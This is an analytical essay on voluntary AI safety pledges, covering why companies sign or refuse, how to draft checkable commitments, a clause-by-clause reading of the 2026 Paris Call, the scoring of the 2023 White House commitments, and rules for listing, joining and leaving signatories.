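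Signing to preempt a law also makes sense only if such a law could pass. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes a model in which governments turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already ruled out something stronger. The White House accord could fit either account. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described massive pressure from the public and lawmakers to regulate the industry, but Duball reported that Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so a federal law may not have been close.

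Some companies may want regulation. According to Innes and Sam (2008), one possible motive for voluntary pollution cuts is the hope of prompting tighter standards that would cost competitors more. A developer that has already paid for extensive safety testing might likewise welcome a law that required a smaller competitor to do the same.

#### Pledges as trials for later rules

A pledge that delays a law can also be useful, because legislators often don't know which rules will work for a new technology, and a pledge lets companies try some of them first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that voluntary measures allow companies to pilot different ways of meeting the same commitment. The 2023 promises to the White House were a stopgap of this kind, and the 2026 accord says that it "may make sense" to put its steps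 into law over time.

Rules written early can become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that technological change had helped make the principles in a recent congressional report on AI obsolete. Trying voluntary pledges first can help avoid this problem, but a trial is useful only if somebody records the results, and Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the 2023 promises. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models the interaction of companies, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delay. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that any savings depend on the companies making a genuine effort.

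Drafters could give the pledge an expiry date and require companies to publish what they tried, so that legislators have a record to work from when it expires.

### A worked example of the decision to join

Suppose an industry has ten firms of equal size. Keeping a pledge would cost each firm 4 and improve its reputation by 1. Without the pledge, there is a 50 per cent chance of a law that would cost each firm 20, an expected cost of 10. Wide membership would cut that chance to 20 per cent and the expected cost to 4, saving each firm an expected 6.

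If all ten firms join, each gains 1 from reputation and 6 from the lower risk of a law, and gives up 4, which leaves it 3 better off than with no pledge. But a firm that expects the others to join whatever it does can gain more by free riding. If it stays out, it loses the reputational gain of 1 but keeps the 4, and it still gets the 6 because a law that never passes doesn't apply to non-members either. It ends up with 6 instead of 3. If all ten firms reason this way, none of them joins and they all get nothing.

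The pledge can make joining worthwhile by offering a benefit only to members. Joining otherwise leaves a firm 3 worse off, even after the reputational gain, so this benefit must be worth more than 3. The table assumes that it is worth 3.5 and that a firm's own choice does not affect whether the law passes. It shows each firm's gain compared with having no pledge.

| The firm's choice | No reserved benefit, others join | No reserved benefit, others stay out | Benefit of 3.5, others join | Benefit of 3.5, others stay out |
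|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Join and comply | 3 | −3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Join and cheat, undetected | 7 | 1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

A firm does better by joining a pledge and complying than by staying out, whatever the other firms do, if members get a benefit that outsiders can't have. That benefit could be a trusted label, lighter inspection or a preference in government purchasing.

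The bottom row shows the problem with a pledge that nobody checks. A firm that signs and ignores its promise gains the reputation without the cost of keeping it, so even without a reserved benefit it does better than an honest outsider. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence of a strong pledge. The reserved benefit makes cheating more attractive, but members can also take it away from a firm that cheats. A firm caught and expelled would lose the 3.5 and the reputational gain of 1, or 4.5 in all. Since cheating saves it 4, the threat of expulsion deters it only if the chance of being caught is above about 89 per cent. If the benefit were worth 7, the firm would stand to lose 8, and any chance above 50 per cent would be enough.

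A firm also has more reason to sign if its signature makes a law less likely. Suppose signing has a net cost of 3 and the law would cost the firm 20. To make up for the cost of signing, its signature would have to cut the chance of the law by 15 percentage points. Ten firms together cut it by only 30 points, an average of 3 each, and a 3-point cut saves the firm an expected 0.6. A giant that the law would cost 200 would save 6 from the same cut, so it would sign even without a benefit reserved for signatories. This is one reason large firms so often sign first.

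A designer can also make the pledge take effect only when all ten firms have signed. The last firm then gains 3 if it signs and nothing if it doesn't, so it should sign. The weakness is that any one firm can block the pledge by refusing to sign.

### Access to governments

A government can reward signatories by giving them attention or by scrutinising them less. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent and then by 50 per cent. The head of the agency invited companies by letter, but the EPA promised participants no preferential treatment. According to Potoski and Prakash, Innes and Sam found that inspection rates nevertheless fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other firms. Those figures alone do not show that the EPA rewarded participants,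 since inspectors may have visited them less often because they were polluting less.

Many US agencies, including the EPA, cannot legally grant firms regulatory relief in return for joining a voluntary programme. By contrast, such relief was an important reason for firms to join the European Union's environmental management scheme.

Access can also mean a say in the rules. The EPA asked companies to help develop Energy Star, its energy efficiency label, which gave them a stake in the programme before it began. At the White House in 2026, the signatories had lunch with President Trump, who sat between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Trump said he would consult the industry before appointing an overseer for the accord. A company that had stayed away would have had less chance to influence that choice, though none of this proves that any company signed to gain influence.

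### Agreement with the aim

Some companies may sign because they agree with the pledge. Sociologists who study voluntary programmes see them as places where members of an industry learn from one another and come to agree on proper behaviour. The UN Global Compact, a programme on corporate responsibility, was designed largely to work this way.

Good evidence of why firms sign is hard to find. The wording of the pledges doesn't show their motives. In the Dutch government's version of the 2026 Paris Call, the signatories reaffirm their "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI, but a firm could sign that sentence whether it was enthusiastic or cynical. Statements at the ceremony aren't much more informative. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the White House accord "a start", and Huang said that there was no conflict between innovation and safety.

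A statement is more persuasive when it could work against the speaker's interests. Rugaber and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown in AI development before the accord. A slowdown would affect his own company. Signing early may also indicate conviction. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the 2023 White House commitments tended to score higher on keeping them. But the highest scorers were also large developers that already belonged to the same industry safety body, so it is difficult to tell whether conviction or resources explains their scores.

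The designer of a pledge doesn't necessarily need to know why firms sign. Potoski and Prakash argue that a programme's effect on what firms do is what matters in the end, and that a programme founded to prevent a law can become more serious later.

### Why firms refuse

Companies seldom explain why they have not signed a pledge, but when they do, they often cite legal concerns. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. These objections only partly apply to a summit declaration, because the code is backed by a statute. Fear of litigation also does not always stop a company from signing. Anthropic warned investors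 in its 2026 prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and signed the White House accord the same week.

Companies also worry that the terms will change. A company may spend heavily to meet a standard, and the sponsor may then tighten it, knowing that members who leave will face bad publicity. Potoski and Prakash suggest that sponsors limit their own power to change the terms. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, can change a standard only with the approval of two-thirds of the members that worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights give companies similar protection by letting them block a motion as a group.

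Rivals outside the pledge can sell the same product without the cost of compliance, which discourages firms from signing. Small firms have particular reason to hesitate, since an auditor or a compliance department takes a larger share of their revenue. It would help with outside rivals if all developers acted together. At the White House, Huang described the developers as "moving together as one", but the six companies included no Chinese developer, and Trump described AI that day as a race with China that would have no second place.

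A company can also join a less demanding scheme instead. After environmental groups sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, the American forestry industry created its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which those groups condemned as too weak. Some pledges also do not fit a company's business. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 White House commitments included tighter security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, even for companies that largely do not develop models.

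Home governments support some voluntary schemes and resist others. Chinese agencies have helped persuade firms to adopt ISO 14001. Nordic governments resisted the Marine Stewardship Council, a fishing label founded by a conservation group and Unilever, and Sweden's government promoted a domestic alternative. A company that depends on its government for contracts or permits has an obvious reason to consider such preferences.

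Stanciuc listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call, so some American companies joined even though the US government did not. Google and Meta, which had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, stayed out. They may have objected to the text or wanted more time, but their absence alone does not show why.

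## Writing promises that can be checked

A firm that signs a pledge and ignores it keeps the reputational benefit until somebody notices, and the wording largely determines whether anybody can. Drafters can test whether an outsider could check a pledge by looking for six elements: who has to act, what they have to do, what the action applies to, the deadline, the evidence that would show whether they did it, and any exceptions. If the text leaves one out, the signatory can fill it in later to suit itself.

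One of the 2023 White House commitments, on rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses in AI systems, comes close to passing and mainly lacks a deadline. One way for a company to meet it was to include those systems in its existing bug bounty programme. The published rules of such a programme normally show what it covers, so outsiders can check them. Salesforce credited itself with keeping this commitment, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because it had not specified that its programme covered its AI systems.

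Other parts of the same pledge are harder to check. In July 2023 it applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company with weaker models had nothing to do. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. Meta said it had done this by publishing information about its models, while Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. The wording supports either reading because it does not specify what evidence would count.

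The actor is usually the easiest element to get right, though published lists of signatories to the 2026 Paris Call differ. It also helps to tailor promises to each company. A 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks based on the services they run.

### The 2026 Paris Call, clause by clause

The verbs matter most in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. A developer can fail to do what it "commits" to, but when it "acknowledges" a risk or "recognizes" the importance of a practice, it has only stated an opinion, which it could go back on only by publicly changing its mind. The table follows the order of the text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

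| Who | Verb | What | Qualifier or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy makers, researchers, developers | "are committed to establishing" | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline, and nobody in charge |
| All | "agree to publish" | Findings of evaluations, in a standard format, with a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All | "commit to ensure" | Compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on there being such standards |
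| Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to pass one |
| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Capabilities, limitations and known risks of models | No audience, format or date |
| Developers | "commit to […] support" | Evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Mechanisms to shut down models | "within their control" |
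| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk that people will remove a model's safeguards | No promise to act |
| Developers | "recognize the importance" | Continuous risk management, monitoring, internal testing, protected reporting lines for researchers | No promise to act |
| Developers | "are committed to working on" | A governance structure with independent oversight | "working on" |
| All | "are committed to" | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | No system named |
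| All | "recognize the value" | Stronger incident reporting, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help | No promise to create one |
| Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | No date |

The promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has no exceptions, because "where appropriate" comes later in the sentence and applies only to outside evaluation. But developers have not promised to disclose these things to the public, so a company could send a confidential memo to one ministry and reasonably say that it had kept its promise.

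The promise about shutdown mechanisms includes the phrase "within their control", which sensibly excludes copies that other people run from released weights, since the developer cannot stop them. A bigger problem is that nobody has promised to show that the mechanism works, for example by publishing the date of a drill and the time it took to stop the model. The text also gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company that could restrict a model but not turn it off might claim that this was enough.

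The pledge on outside evaluation is the most heavily qualified. In a single sentence, developers agree to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer decides. If a developer currently allows no outside evaluation, refusing an evaluator would be consistent with its existing practices.

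In this respect the 2026 wording is weaker than the 2023 wording. The White House commitments called for testing involving independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both texts. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had found public evidence of outside testing at only eight of the 16 companies they examined, so the softer wording may be closer to what companies were prepared to do.

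The safeguards clause mentions "abliteration", a technique for altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers acknowledge both this risk and the benefits of releasing weights openly. Several signatories publish open-weight models, so they had an obvious interest in how the clause balanced the two, but it contains nothing an outsider can check.

Governments made one promise that anyone could test, which was to offer secure channels for whistleblowers. A resident of Finland or Canada could check whether their government offers one. The promise would pass most of the drafting test if it included a date.

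President Macron's summary on the day was more definite than the declaration. In a post reproduced by Stanciuc, he wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models' risks, and better sharing of alerts after serious incidents. The declaration commits its signatories, in general terms, to sharing information. But on serious incidents it only recognises the value of doing more, and its promise of independent evaluation is the one with all the qualifications. Anyone judging a signatory should use the declaration rather than the announcement.

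### CeSIA's criticism and the case for flexible wording

The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc points out. Its signatories did not agree on any capability that no model should have, or on any level of danger at which all of them would stop. The French safety group CeSIA also complained about the call's weak enforcement. It had made a similar complaint in February 2026, in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), about the declaration from the New Delhi summit, which was organised into seven "chakras", or pillars, such as democratising AI resources.

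Better drafting would answer only part of this criticism. A promise such as "Each company will publish a newsletter about safety every January" is easy to check but would protect nobody. Better drafting also could not produce a shared risk limit unless the signatories wanted one. If they did, they would still need to agree on which capability it covered, which test would measure that capability and what result would trigger a halt.

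CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, has explained why this is difficult. He helped organise a public appeal in September 2025 that urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 but did not specify what the lines should be. When a critic objected, he replied that the exact wording was finicky and needed a dedicated negotiation. He wrote that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team had been unsure how to word one.

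This is a fair defence of an appeal, which asks others to negotiate, but it is less convincing for a pledge, whose signatories have to act themselves. Still, some flexibility is unavoidable. The Paris Call's signatories ranged from OpenAI to Synthesia, which makes software for generating video presenters, and it would be absurd to require the same biological weapons tests of both. A definition of "frontier model" would handle such differences better than "where appropriate" does, but the declaration doesn't have one.

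Vague wording doesn't always attract the signatures it is meant to. Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 partly because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. The United States also refused, but observers widely attributed this partly to something the statement did include, its language on diversity and inclusion.

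Companies may also prefer loose wording because breaking a precise promise is embarrassing. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model until it had shown that its safety measures were adequate. When it dropped this promise in early 2026, CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* could report that the company had broken with its flagship commitment. A company that had promised to "recognize the importance" of adequate safety measures could have made the same change without anyone noticing. This is a reason for the public to want precision, but it also means that companies willing to be precise receive more criticism than those that never were.

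As a compromise, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the main text short and putting the detail in an appendix. The signatories can then revise the appendix as the technology changes, without reopening the whole pledge.

### Measuring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues' study shows how much work vaguely worded promises leave for whoever checks them. The White House's three-page text contained eight commitments but no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an extract from the text, and applied them to 16 companies. They made 480 judgements, using evidence gathered up to 31 December 2024.

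In the seventh commitment, on research into the risks AI poses to society, for example, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage the risks of AI. Each of the first four became an indicator. The fifth has no indicator of its own, presumably because it was too broad to score.

Each of the four then needed a scoring rule, and another team could defend different choices. A company earned the point for its trust and safety team if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified. For protecting children, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against that goal. Meta got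 the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Adobe's research on fairness did not count as safety research, although the commitment's title mentions bias and discrimination.

Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 per cent. They called this substantial agreement, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. About half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the remaining 117 cases until it agreed. The researchers blamed the disagreements mainly on the wording of the commitments and the unevenness of the companies' documents.

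The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
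| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of 17 per cent for model weights, but its results section gives 23. The figures differ because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The choice between the two figures changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

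#### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had done something, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published themselves, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Yet only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have guarded its model weights perfectly and scored zero because it did not disclose how, which can be sensible for security. Anthropic, for example, described tools for managing access to its systems but lost a point because it did not specifically mention restricting access to weights.

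The researchers argue that there is usually something a company could safely disclose. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so some disclosure was evidently possible. But the low score could reflect poor security, poor disclosure or both, and the data don't show which.

Scores can also mislead. Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce audio or images, and all eight received full points for marking such content because they had none to mark. Those 32 points are about an eighth of all the points in the study. Excluding those scores lowers the average from 53 to 50 per cent. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which is a rather weak test of whether it shares information.

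#### Why the scores don't show that the pledge worked

Even a company with a perfect score might have behaved the same way without the pledge. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after they had signed, and did not score any companies that hadn't signed. Some of the conduct they credited predated the pledge. For example, Adobe earned a point for forming the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it had announced in 2019. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but the researchers note that market forces clearly encourage this, since reporting capabilities also helps companies sell their models.

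The early signatories scored an average of 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight companies that signed in September 2023, but this gap does not show that the pledge improved them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies could have scored higher even without signing. Testing this would require scores from before July 2023 and a comparison group of similar companies that never signed.

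The scores are also based on each company's leading model at the end of 2024, such as Claude 3.5 for Anthropic and Nova for Amazon, and developers have since released many newer ones. An earlier assessment by MIT Technology Review, on the pledge's first anniversary, relied on answers from six of the first seven signatories. It found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly agrees with the later scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers every year on 100 indicators, but it measures general openness, so it can't replace a new assessment of this pledge. Wang and colleagues released the reasons and sources for all their judgements, so somebody else could repeat the exercise with newer evidence.

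The companies could make their promises much easier to check. Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments on a web page, with what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges require something similar from every signatory, such as a report after six months.

### Rewriting a clause

The Paris Call's promise on independent evaluation is a good candidate for redrafting, because its purpose is clear and its qualifications leave so little of it. A checkable version might read:

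> Before releasing a new frontier model, each developer will give at least one outside evaluator 20 working days to test the model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The developer and the evaluator must have no financial stake in each other, and the developer may not veto the findings. Within 30 days of the release, the developer will publish the evaluator's name, the dates and type of access, and the evaluator's own summary of its findings. The evaluator may leave out details that would help people misuse the model. A developer that releases a frontier model without this evaluation will publish its reasons on the day of release. The annex defines "frontier model" by scores on named tests, and signatories will revise it every six months.

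| Element | Paris Call | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Developers of frontier models | Each developer that releases a frontier model |
| Action | "support the evaluation" | Give an outside evaluator access, then publish the result |
| Object | Models, with no definition | Models above the scores in the annex |
| Deadline | None | Before release for testing, 30 days after it for publication |
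| Evidence | None | Evaluator's name, dates, type of access and summary |
| Exceptions | "where appropriate", as the developer sees fit | Dangerous details, and releases for which the developer publishes its reasons |

The numbers are open to negotiation. Twenty working days may be too long for a minor update and too short for a model much more advanced than the last one. But a month after the release, an outsider needs to be able to check whether the developer named an evaluator, whether the dates show 20 working days of access before release, whether the evaluator's summary is public, and, if there was no evaluation, whether the developer gave its reasons on the day of release. Two people scoring a developer on these points should seldom disagree. A score of zero would also be more informative than it was in Wang and colleagues' study, because saying nothing would itself breach the pledge.

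The exception is deliberately broad. A developer in a hurry can skip the evaluation and still keep the pledge if it publicly explains why. Removing that option would make the promise stronger, but fewer developers would probably sign. Even with the exception, a developer would have to consider how its explanation will look if the model later causes harm.

This clause leaves some gaps. The developer chooses the evaluator and may choose a lenient one, although publishing the evaluator's name lets others judge that. The clause covers only released models, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside had tested it. A stricter version could cover training and internal use, as the Paris Call's shutdown promise already does, but outsiders would then need some way to learn that an unreleased model exists.

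## How firms join, leave and are removed

A checkable promise is of little use if nobody can tell which companies have made it. Whether people can tell depends on how the pledge admits companies, who keeps the list of signatories, and what happens when a signatory leaves, changes owner or stops trying to keep its promise.

### Ways in

The easiest way to recruit firms is through an online form. The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* lists 277 organisations that have endorsed its ethical principles. The declaration has no government backing, so it isn't a joint pledge, but its list illustrates the results of open sign-up. The list has separate entries for "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", both Canadian companies, and it classifies the Liberal Party of Quebec as a government institution. These errors are minor, but if nobody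 checked the signatories' names, it is unlikely that anyone checked their conduct. The 2018 Paris Call also takes applications through its website, which helps explain how it reached 706 companies.

A host government that invites companies gets far fewer signatures but can choose the companies that matter. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, so ten well-chosen companies may matter more than 700 others. President Macron brought together around 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the 2026 Paris Call, and ten companies signed. However, a host may invite a company because it is a national champion or because its chief executive is available, and outsiders can't tell why it was chosen. Companies that want to join later also have no obvious way to do so. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reported that the call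 remained open to new endorsements, but the declaration does not specify whom a company should contact or what it must show.

Existing members can also decide who joins, using written criteria. The Voluntary Principles and the private security code association work roughly like this. In technology, the nearest equivalent is an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. It expects applicants to ban terrorist content in their terms of service, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to respecting human rights, among other things. All of this can be checked before a company joins, but checking takes staff, keeps membership small and gives established companies a chance to keep out a competitor.

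Pledge designers who want many supporters and committed signatories could let anyone endorse the text online, but list a company as a signatory only after it has filed its first report.

### What a depositary does

Every large treaty has a depositary, a state or international organisation that looks after it. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 560 treaties. The work is clerical. Under Article 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the depositary keeps the original text, sends out certified copies, receives signatures, checks that they are in proper form, and tells the other parties about them. Article 76 requires it to act impartially.

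The 2026 Paris Call has no depositary, and within a day governments had published copies that disagreed.

| | Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Government of the Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
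| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |
| Areas that urgently need results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same three, plus verification |
| Status of the list | Open to endorsements and "being updated" | Not stated |

#### Who has signed

Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch page doesn't show that the company withdrew. The four civil society groups are missing too, and they are very unlikely to have all changed their minds overnight. Sakana AI is Japanese, and Japan first appears on this same list, but that doesn't prove a connection, and a typing error would explain the omission equally well. Press reports don't settle the question either. On the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page went up, Stanciuc still named Sakana AI among the companies, but she also still counted six countries, so she was probably working from the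 earlier list.

The signing dates are also inconsistent. According to the Dutch page, all nine governments signed on Monday 9 November. Canada's page, which officials last edited that evening, gives that date for only six. Either the other three signed very late that day, or they signed after the ceremony and the Dutch page lists them under the ceremony's date.

The Dutch list is the later of the two, so it is the better evidence on states. It is safest to say that Sakana AI signed on 9 November and that its current status is unconfirmed. The company and the Élysée may be able to confirm it. France hosted the meeting, so it is the obvious government to keep the list, although the declaration doesn't assign it that task.

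France had the same difficulty after the AI summit it hosted in February 2025. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, in *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, reported the Élysée as saying that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. The copy of the declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including Cambodia. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* omits Cambodia and lists Estonia twice, so the totals match even though the lists differ.

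#### Which text they signed

Canada's page may lack the word "verification" because Canadian officials posted an early draft, before French officials added the word. The page went up at 13:40, presumably Ottawa time, about an hour before the time on the Élysée's version. But Canadian officials edited their page later that day and still did not add the word.

The reference to verification appears in a description of what the participants agreed was urgent, not in a promise, so nobody can break the pledge by ignoring it. In a later negotiation, a government that wanted inspections of AI developers might still argue that all the signatories had called verification urgent, and Canada could reply that its text does not say this.

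Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to correct errors in a treaty. The depositary tells the signatories about the error, proposes a correction and sets a time limit for objections. If nobody objects, the depositary corrects the text. If the error is only in a certified copy, the depositary sends out a correction.

Translation creates a further problem. The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026) has the same time stamp as the English version, but its title has only "sécurité" where the English has "safety and security". The Paris Call has no clause specifying whether both versions are authentic, which a treaty in two languages would normally include.

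### Ways out

A company can leave most technology pledges by announcing that it is leaving, and it can also stop keeping its promises without telling anyone. A state that leaves a treaty, by contrast, usually has to give notice. If the treaty allows withdrawal but has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice.

Companies probably go silent more often than they announce an exit, because silence usually avoids the criticism that an announcement attracts. A company joins the UN Global Compact with a letter from its chief executive and must then report on its progress every year. The Compact deals with silence by eventually expelling companies that fail to report and publishing their names. It has removed thousands of companies this way, without having to decide whether any of them had behaved badly.

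#### New names and new owners

A company that changes its name should remain a signatory, because it is still the same legal person. Facebook, for example, signed the Christchurch Call in 2019 and became Meta two years later. Whoever keeps the list still has to update it, or readers looking for Meta won't find it. A list can also include the same business twice. The original supporters of the Christchurch Call included both Google and YouTube, which Google owns.

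When one company absorbs another in a merger or takeover, the law normally transfers the absorbed company's contracts and debts to the surviving company. A non-binding pledge is neither a contract nor a debt, so the surviving company can reasonably say that it never made the pledge.

AI companies can also combine without a formal takeover. Inflection, a chatbot developer, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. The following March, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection continued as a separate business and remained a signatory, but most of the people who could have kept its commitments had moved to Microsoft. The damage was limited because Microsoft had signed the same commitments, but the list of signatories would have been the same if the staff had gone to a company that had not signed.

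#### New leaders

A new chief executive or US president may not feel bound by a predecessor's promises. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the promises that the Biden White House had asked companies to make in 2023 were not part of that order. Under their own terms, they were to last until regulation replaced them, so they remained in place after Biden left office. It is not clear whom a company should have notified if it wanted to leave.

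### Twitter and the EU disinformation code

The best-documented exit from a technology pledge is Twitter's from the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the first version in October 2018, at the urging of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission later found that the code lacked common measures of success and asked for a stronger version.

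The 2022 version had 34 signatories, including companies, fact-checkers and campaign groups, and contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Signatories promised, for example, to stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data. Each signatory chose the commitments relevant to its services. The largest platforms had to report every six months.

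Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. When the signatories published their first reports in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's for being short of data and containing nothing on support for fact-checkers. On 26 May Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market, announced on Twitter that the company had left the code, adding, "You can run but you can't hide." The company gave no public explanation.

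Breton was referring to the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission had already designated Twitter a very large platform under the act, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. From late August 2023, Twitter, by then renamed X, had to assess and reduce the risks its service posed to society, which can include disinformation. It also had to keep a public archive of advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay for an annual independent audit. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

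After leaving the code, the company no longer had to write the six-monthly reports, take part in the signatories' task force or carry out specific measures such as cooperating with fact-checkers, but it remained subject to the law. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation that covered, among other things, whether X was doing enough against the manipulation of information. Two years later it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue ticks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The fine was not for leaving the code, although Twitter had once made voluntary promises on both advertising transparency and access for researchers.

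In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Joining is still voluntary, but the annual audits of very large platforms now also cover whether signatories keep their commitments. Because X is outside the code, it avoids that part of the audit, but it also gave up a recognised way of showing that it is reducing its risks and has to show this by other means. According to the Act's preamble, if a platform refuses an invitation to take part in such a code without a proper explanation, regulators may consider the refusal when deciding whether it has broken the law.

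Google also retreated from the code. In January 2025, shortly before the conversion, it told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the commitments on fact-checking. This partial exit received less attention than Twitter's, and the list of signatories did not show it because Google remained a signatory.

Not every place where technology companies do business has a law like the Digital Services Act. Where there is no such law, a company that left the Seoul commitments or the 2026 Paris Call could face almost no consequences except criticism and liability for statements it had already made.

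### Minimum rules

Most of these problems come from missing paperwork, and five fairly cheap rules would prevent them.

1. One named office keeps a dated public list. Each entry gives the signatory's legal name, the date it signed and the commitments it accepted. When a company leaves, the office adds the date and keeps the old entry visible, so that nobody has to guess what an omission means.

2. There is one authentic text, at one web address, with a version number and a statement of which languages count. Governments link to it and do not paste their own copies. To correct an error, the office circulates the correction and allows, say, 14 days for objections.

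3. A company that wants to leave, or to drop a single commitment, gives 90 days' notice with reasons, and the office publishes its letter. The company also reports on the period up to its departure. Nobody can force it to do any of this, but leaving without notice would then be a breach that anyone could see.

4. A renamed company remains a signatory. If a signatory merges, is sold, or transfers its frontier models or most of the staff who build them, it tells the office within 30 days whether the company taking over accepts the pledge. If that company doesn't answer, the list records that it has not accepted. This wording would cover a deal like the one between Inflection and Microsoft.

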